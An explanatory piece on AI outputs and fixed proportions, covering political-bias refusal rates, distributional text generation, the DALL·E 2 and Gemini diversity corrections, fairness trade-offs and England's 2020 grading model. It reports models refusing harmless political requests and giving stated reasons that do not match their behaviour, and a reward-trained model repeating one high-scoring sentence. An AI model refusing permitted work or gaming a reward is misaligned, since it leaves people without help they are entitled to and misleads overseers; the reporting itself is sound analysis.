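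Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed less political bias in OpenAI's own tests than any of the company's earlier models. It also quotes Anthropic's admission that nobody agrees on how to define or measure political bias. The two companies' results are therefore hard to compare, and each company has an interest in how its own models score.

More recent Claude models refuse less and give more balanced answers. Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused 2.1% of the political prompts through the API, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5, and scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9%. But the measures don't always improve together. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for even-handedness through the API, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5, but acknowledged opposing views in 41.4% of cases, down from 45.7%.

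An assistant could also achieve equal refusal rates by refusing everyone. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini repeatedly refused to answer questions from two political quizzes. Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, so a high score doesn't mean a model will answer every political question.

Requests with matching wording aren't always equivalent. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, sent ten models the same requests about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of those places actively enforce laws against political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick about those five places, and 14% of such requests about the other five.

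Unlike with some other requests, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups when the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion. But when the models did answer, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, often citing safety or legal risks.

Claude Opus 4 mentioned risks to individuals when it refused one request for a protest flyer. Such a flyer can put its author in more danger in Thailand than in Britain, and a developer could argue that this justifies different refusal rates. But the Board sent its requests from Australia, and it considers political criticism protected under international human rights law wherever the target is. Some models also cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what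 caused a refusal, and it could not determine whether the difference in refusal rates came from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else.

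## Fixed proportions across categories and groups of people

Developers can balance an assistant's refusals between political sides, which controls how often it answers each side. They can also set proportions for what the answers contain, for example that half of the biographies a language model writes should be about women. Such a target is hard to train for with methods that score one output at a time, because no single biography can meet it. If developers rewarded the model for every biography of a woman, training would push the share towards 100% rather than 50%.

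### Generating text to a target share

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat the target as a constraint on the whole distribution of texts. Many distributions meet it, including one that produces only two biographies, one of a woman and one of a man. They choose the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, so that the new model keeps as much as possible of the original's fluency and variety. That distribution is unique, and when the targets are shares between 0% and 100% it typically has the form

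new probability of a text ∝ original probability × e^(λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ is a feature of the text, such as one that equals 1 if the text is about a woman and 0 if it isn't. Each λ is a number chosen so that the average of the matching feature meets the target.

In their main example, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women 7.4% of the time. The odds of a woman were therefore 0.074/0.926, or 0.08. A share of 50% requires odds of 1, so e^λ is 12.5 and λ is 2.53. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before, and each biography of a man 0.54 times as likely. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same. If the original model was twice as likely to write about a certain female novelist as about a certain female chemist, it still is. The calculation is the same as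 in prior matching, but here it changes which texts the model writes instead of how it labels them.

Other proportions can change as a side effect. Suppose 20% of the men's biographies and 10% of the women's are about athletes. Raising the share of women to 50% then lowers the share of athletes from 19.3% to 15%. A developer who wants to keep the share of athletes has to add a second constraint with its own λ.

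The method finds λ by sampling texts from the original model, weighting each one by e^(λφ), and adjusting λ until the weighted share meets the target. But the formula gives only the relative probabilities of complete texts, while a language model writes word by word, so the method trains a new model to imitate the target distribution. At each step, an existing model generates a text, and training makes the new model more likely to write it. The size of the step is proportional to the text's probability under the target formula divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Whenever the new model gets closer to the target than the model generating the texts, it replaces that model.

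The trained model wrote about women roughly 36% of the time, a large increase that still fell well short of 50%. In a second experiment, the researchers set four targets at once:

| Subject of biography | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

Science, the rarest subject at the start, ended furthest from its target, probably because the early samples contained few scientists to learn from. When the researchers required every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women, 74.7% of the model's biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women. The formula meets its targets, but training only approximates the formula, so a developer still has to measure the finished model's output.

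Khalifa and colleagues also compared their method with reward-based training on simpler requirements that every text had to meet, such as sounding very positive. One reward-based method scored each text by its probability under the same target formula. It produced the same sentence in all 10,000 samples, because repeating one high-scoring text is the easiest way to maximize such a reward.

### One share for every prompt

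The biography model wrote without prompts, but an image generator works from a prompt, and some prompts leave more open than others. For example, "a doctor" could be a man or a woman, while "a pope" would be a man.

Suppose a generator receives 900 requests for a doctor and 100 for a pope. It shows women in 20% of the pictures of doctors and 0.1% of the pictures of popes, and its developer wants women in half of all pictures. The developer could pursue this in several ways:

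| Rule | Doctors shown as women | Popes shown as women | Women in all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20% | 0.1% | 18% |
| Half for every prompt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One weight, fitted to the overall share | 55.5% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Half for open prompts only | 50% | 0.1% | 45% |

The second and third rules both meet the target exactly, but one produces 50 female popes and the other an average of 0.5. The single weight multiplies the odds of a woman by 5 for every prompt, which barely changes the results where the generator was already almost certain. However, it has to show women in more than half of the pictures of doctors to make up for the popes being almost all male. The last rule is probably closest to what the developer wanted, but it misses the overall target, and the overall share of women it produces would change with the mix of requests. It also requires a way to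 recognize which prompts are open.

An overall share is a poor way to detect this problem. If one request in 100 were for a pope, the second rule would get half of those pictures wrong, but they would make up only 0.5% of all pictures. The developer would still see the intended overall share of 50%.

OpenAI made two corrections of this kind to DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. The first addressed a side effect of filtering graphic and explicit images out of the training data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on the filtered data sometimes generated more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data. OpenAI therefore gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had made too rare. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that filtering had changed the frequency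 of the words "woman" and "man" by 14% and 6%, and that the new weights reduced both changes to about 1%.

This correction aimed to restore the proportions in the data before filtering, which OpenAI could measure. It removed the imbalance the filter had added but left any imbalance that already existed.

The second correction aimed to make DALL·E 2's images of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the technique applies when a prompt describes a person without specifying race or gender, as "firefighter" does. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* dates the announcement to July 18, 2022. About half of the world's people are women, but far fewer of its firefighters are, so a generator's images of firefighters can't match both proportions.

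In OpenAI's tests, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That measures whether people noticed more variety, not how close the shares came to those of the world's population or whether the pictures still fitted the prompts. The shares would also be hard to measure, since invented people have no gender or ethnicity beyond what a viewer sees in them. NBC News' *No quick fix* describes a complaint by Max Woolf, a data scientist at BuzzFeed, that the updated model followed his prompts less accurately. Other users reported the same problem and suspected that the diversity technique caused it, but their examples can't show how common it was.

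Google had more serious trouble in February 2024, when users found that its Gemini assistant drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity. SiliconANGLE's *Google admits its Gemini AI was problematic with racially diverse images* (2024) gives America's founding fathers and the popes as examples. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" and that Google paused the image tool.

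Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He writes that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

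Raghavan gives two kinds of request that should not produce a range of people: those that name the type of person, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", and those set in a particular cultural or historical context. A rule like OpenAI's, which depends on whether the prompt specifies race or gender, covers the first kind but could miss the second. For example, "the founding fathers signing the Constitution" doesn't specify race, but the race of the signers is a matter of historical record.

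Google's account gives no target share and few technical details, so the case doesn't show the effect of any particular quota. But it supports the broader point that an adjustment suited to an average prompt can be wrong for a prompt that already determines the attribute being adjusted. The developer needs to check whether the whole request leaves that attribute open, which is harder than checking for certain words.

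A system could make that check when it rewrites the prompt. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* found in tests in March and April 2024 that DALL·E 3 expanded a request to "generate a banana" into a detailed paragraph before drawing. The language model doing the rewriting could add "a woman" to some requests for a surgeon and leave a request for a pope unchanged. Testing historical, cultural and open prompts separately would be the easiest way to find its mistakes.

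### Equal rates for two groups

Systems that make decisions about real people can be wrong in a way that a picture of an imaginary doctor can't. A common fairness rule, *demographic parity*, requires a system to give positive decisions to two groups at the same rate. For example, a bank might have to approve the same share of loan applications from each. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under this rule

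error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

where π_A and π_B are the groups' base rates, here the shares of applicants who would repay a loan.

To prove this, let q be the approval rate that both groups share. Within each group, the error rate is at least the difference between q and the group's base rate, by the same counting argument that gives the error floor for a single population. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |q − π_A| + |q − π_B|, which is at least |π_A − π_B| by the triangle inequality.

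Suppose 60% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's would repay, and the bank can rank the applicants in each group perfectly:

| Approval rate for both groups | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% wrongly refused | none | 20% |
| 50% | 10% wrongly refused | 10% wrongly approved | 20% |
| 60% | none | 20% wrongly approved | 20% |
| 70% | 10% wrongly approved | 30% wrongly approved | 40% |

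Any approval rate q between the two base rates gives the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates, 20%. Changing q within that range only shifts errors from one group to the other. At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more, which is half the difference between the base rates.

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their size. If group A makes up 90% of applicants, an approval rate of 60% gives an overall error rate of 2%, compared with 10% at an approval rate of 50%. A bank that wanted the fewest errors under demographic parity would therefore choose 60%, and all the errors would be in group B. Whether this harms group B depends on how a wrong approval affects the borrower, who gets the money but fails to repay it.

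If the rule is loosened so that the two approval rates may differ by up to 5 percentage points, the minimum sum falls from 20% to 15% by the same argument. Zhao and Gordon also prove bounds for systems that learn internal features with nearly the same distribution in both groups, an approach similar to making two datasets look alike.

Other definitions of fairness allow a perfect classifier when base rates differ. One of them, *equalized odds*, requires the same recall and the same false-positive rate in both groups. If recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10%, the bank approves 52% of group A and 38% of group B. But approvals are then more reliable in group A, where precision is 92%, than in group B, where it is 84%. Zhao and Gordon cite a proof by Alexandra Chouldechova that when base rates differ, no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can have the same error rates in both groups and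 also make its decisions equally reliable in both, so a designer has to choose which to equalize.

### What the labels record

The bound compares decisions with labels, and critics can reply that the labels may be biased. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in each of two groups would succeed in a job. Past managers correctly recorded all 500 in group A as successes, but wrongly recorded 100 of the 500 in group B as failures. The recorded base rates are then 50% for group A and 40% for group B.

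A system that selected exactly the people who would succeed would select half of each group. Judged by the records, it would make no errors in group A and have an error rate of 10% in group B, which is the minimum the theorem requires. All 100 of those errors are mistakes in the records. A system that agreed perfectly with the records would appear to make no errors, but it would wrongly reject 100 people.

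However, equal selection rates don't guarantee that the system finds those people. If the managers' mistakes were random, a model trained on the records might still rank group B correctly, and raising its selection rate to 50% would help the right people. But if the managers had undervalued everyone from a certain town, the model would learn to give people from that town low scores, and the 100 extra places could all go to people who would fail. Group B's true error rate would then rise from 10% to 20%, with 100 people wrongly rejected and 100 wrongly selected. As with score drift, fixing the rate works only if the scores rank people correctly.

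A second reply is that the labels are accurate but have an unjust cause. For example, Group B's base rate may really be lower because its members went to worse schools. The errors in the bound are then real, and some of the people selected will struggle in the job. An employer might still choose equal rates, on the grounds that applicants shouldn't be disadvantaged by an injustice they did not cause. The theorem gives a minimum for the errors from this choice, but it doesn't show whether they are worth accepting.

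Testing whether the labels are biased requires evidence that doesn't come from the same records. An employer could hire a small random sample of the people the model would reject and have assessors judge their work without knowing which group each person belongs to. If many of those from group B did well, the group's recorded base rate was too low. A larger sample could also show which kinds of people the records had undervalued.

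### England's exam grades in 2020

In 2020 England imposed fixed proportions on the exam grades of a whole year group. Because of the pandemic, the government cancelled the summer exams, including A levels, the subject exams that students usually take at 18 and universities use for admissions. Teachers instead submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) describes how Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical model to turn this information into final grades. The model did not involve AI.

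Ofqual didn't want to use the teachers' grades unadjusted because they would have raised the share of A-level entries with an A or A*, the two highest grades, from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. The regulator was also concerned about fairness between schools, since students with generous teachers would have had an advantage over equally good students with strict ones.

The model therefore calculated a grade distribution for each subject in each school. In Ofqual's worked example, 89 students had taken the subject at the school in the previous three years, and 42.7% of them had achieved a B or better. The model then adjusted this figure for differences in ability between year groups. A national table showed how students with given results at 16 usually did in the subject. Applied to the school, it predicted a B or better for 38.3% of the earlier students and 43.7% of the current ones. The adjustment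 was

predicted share = past share + match rate × (expected share now − expected share in past years)

The match rate is the share of students with earlier results on record, in either the past or the current group, whichever share is lower. Here it was 89%, so the predicted share was 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%.

The model made the same calculation for every grade and then filled the quotas from the teachers' ranking. Of the 35 current students, the top 3 got an A*, the next 5 an A, and so on down to the last-ranked student, who got a U (ungraded). The teachers' opinion of that student's work affected the grade only through the ranking. The student got a U because a few earlier students had, and the adjusted distribution still assigned 3.1% of grades to it, or about one student in 35. Finally, exam boards set national cut-offs that could move students close to a boundary up or down a grade.

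An exceptional student at a school with weak past results could do badly under this procedure. Suppose nobody at a school had achieved an A* in three years, and this year's class of 30 is like the earlier ones except that a student from the top tenth of the national ability range has replaced one from the middle. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of students in the top tenth achieved an A*, compared with 0.5% in the middle. The replacement therefore raises the predicted share of A* grades from zero to about 1.2%, or 0.36 of a student. The procedure gave the top-ranked student an A* only if the prediction reached at least half a student, so this student would not get one unless the final national step raised their grade. If the class had two such students, one of them would get an A*.

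Ofqual had foreseen part of the problem. In its published decisions on the model, it said that a school's past results would generally count for more than the teachers' grades, and that the model would not reflect trends of improvement, because of the risk of unfairness. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a collection of emails from a freedom-of-information request, includes a warning that students would "be judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit".

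### Who lost grades

The model lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most of the changes were by one grade, but about 25,000 entries dropped by two grades or more. Some of the reductions were justified, since the teachers' grades were too high on average. The regulator's interviews suggested this was because most teachers had predicted how a student would do on a good day.

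Most of this did not apply to small classes. Past results from a handful of students are too unreliable to predict a distribution, so the model gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had few students in a subject, and used only teachers' grades when it had very few. Ofqual could have kept the national totals fixed by grading larger classes more harshly, but decided against it. Grades therefore rose most in subjects with small classes. In Latin, the share of students with an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics.

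The exception also seems to have favoured independent schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019 at these fee-charging schools, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further-education colleges. Class size is a plausible explanation, because independent schools often teach small classes and colleges large ones, but the students at each type of school may also have changed.

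Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against students from particular social or ethnic backgrounds. The model could still have treated many individuals badly. Because it reproduced each school's past results, the average grades of large groups stayed close to those of earlier years. Those averages are weak evidence of whether the right students within a group got the high grades, or whether students at schools that had improved were graded fairly.

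### How accurate the grades were

To test the model, Ofqual used it to predict the 2019 A-level results, for which the real grades were known:

| Subject | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Biology | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| French | 49.7% | 91.7% |
| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

These figures include small classes, for which the regulator later relied more on teachers. They were also calculated as if teachers had ranked their students correctly, so the wrong grades in the test came from the predicted distributions, not from ranking errors. Real rankings contain mistakes and would probably have made the grades less accurate.

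As with the essay marks earlier, mistakes in a distribution of ordered grades add up across the boundaries. Suppose the 35 students in Ofqual's example were slightly better than predicted, so that two more deserved to be above each of the five boundaries from A* to D. The model would give 10 students a grade too low, two at each boundary. Chance alone can cause differences this large. If each student independently had a 47.5% chance of a B or better, the number who achieved it would typically differ from the prediction by about three.

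Ofqual pointed out that ordinary marking is imperfect too. Its earlier research had estimated how often examiners' marks lead to the grade a senior examiner would have given, and the results covered a similar range across subjects. But an examiner's mistake concerns a student's own work, and another examiner can correct it by marking the paper again. Students had no exam papers to re-mark in 2020, and when a school's predicted distribution was too low, it lowered several classmates' grades at once.

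More complicated models would not have helped much. Ofqual compared 11 approaches, including several that used regression to predict grades from students' earlier results. In this comparison, the approach it chose predicted 65.7% of biology grades correctly, and the most accurate approach predicted 66.4%. In French the figures were 50.0% and 52.2%. All 11 approaches lacked direct evidence of what the students could do in the subject by the summer of 2020.

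*Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that, in the end, every student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. At least 37.7% of A-level entries must therefore have received an A or A*, about 50% more than the year before. The change restored the grades of students whom the model had marked down because of their schools' past results. It also removed the check on generous teachers, so a student whose teacher had predicted strictly could end up with a lower grade than an equally good student elsewhere.
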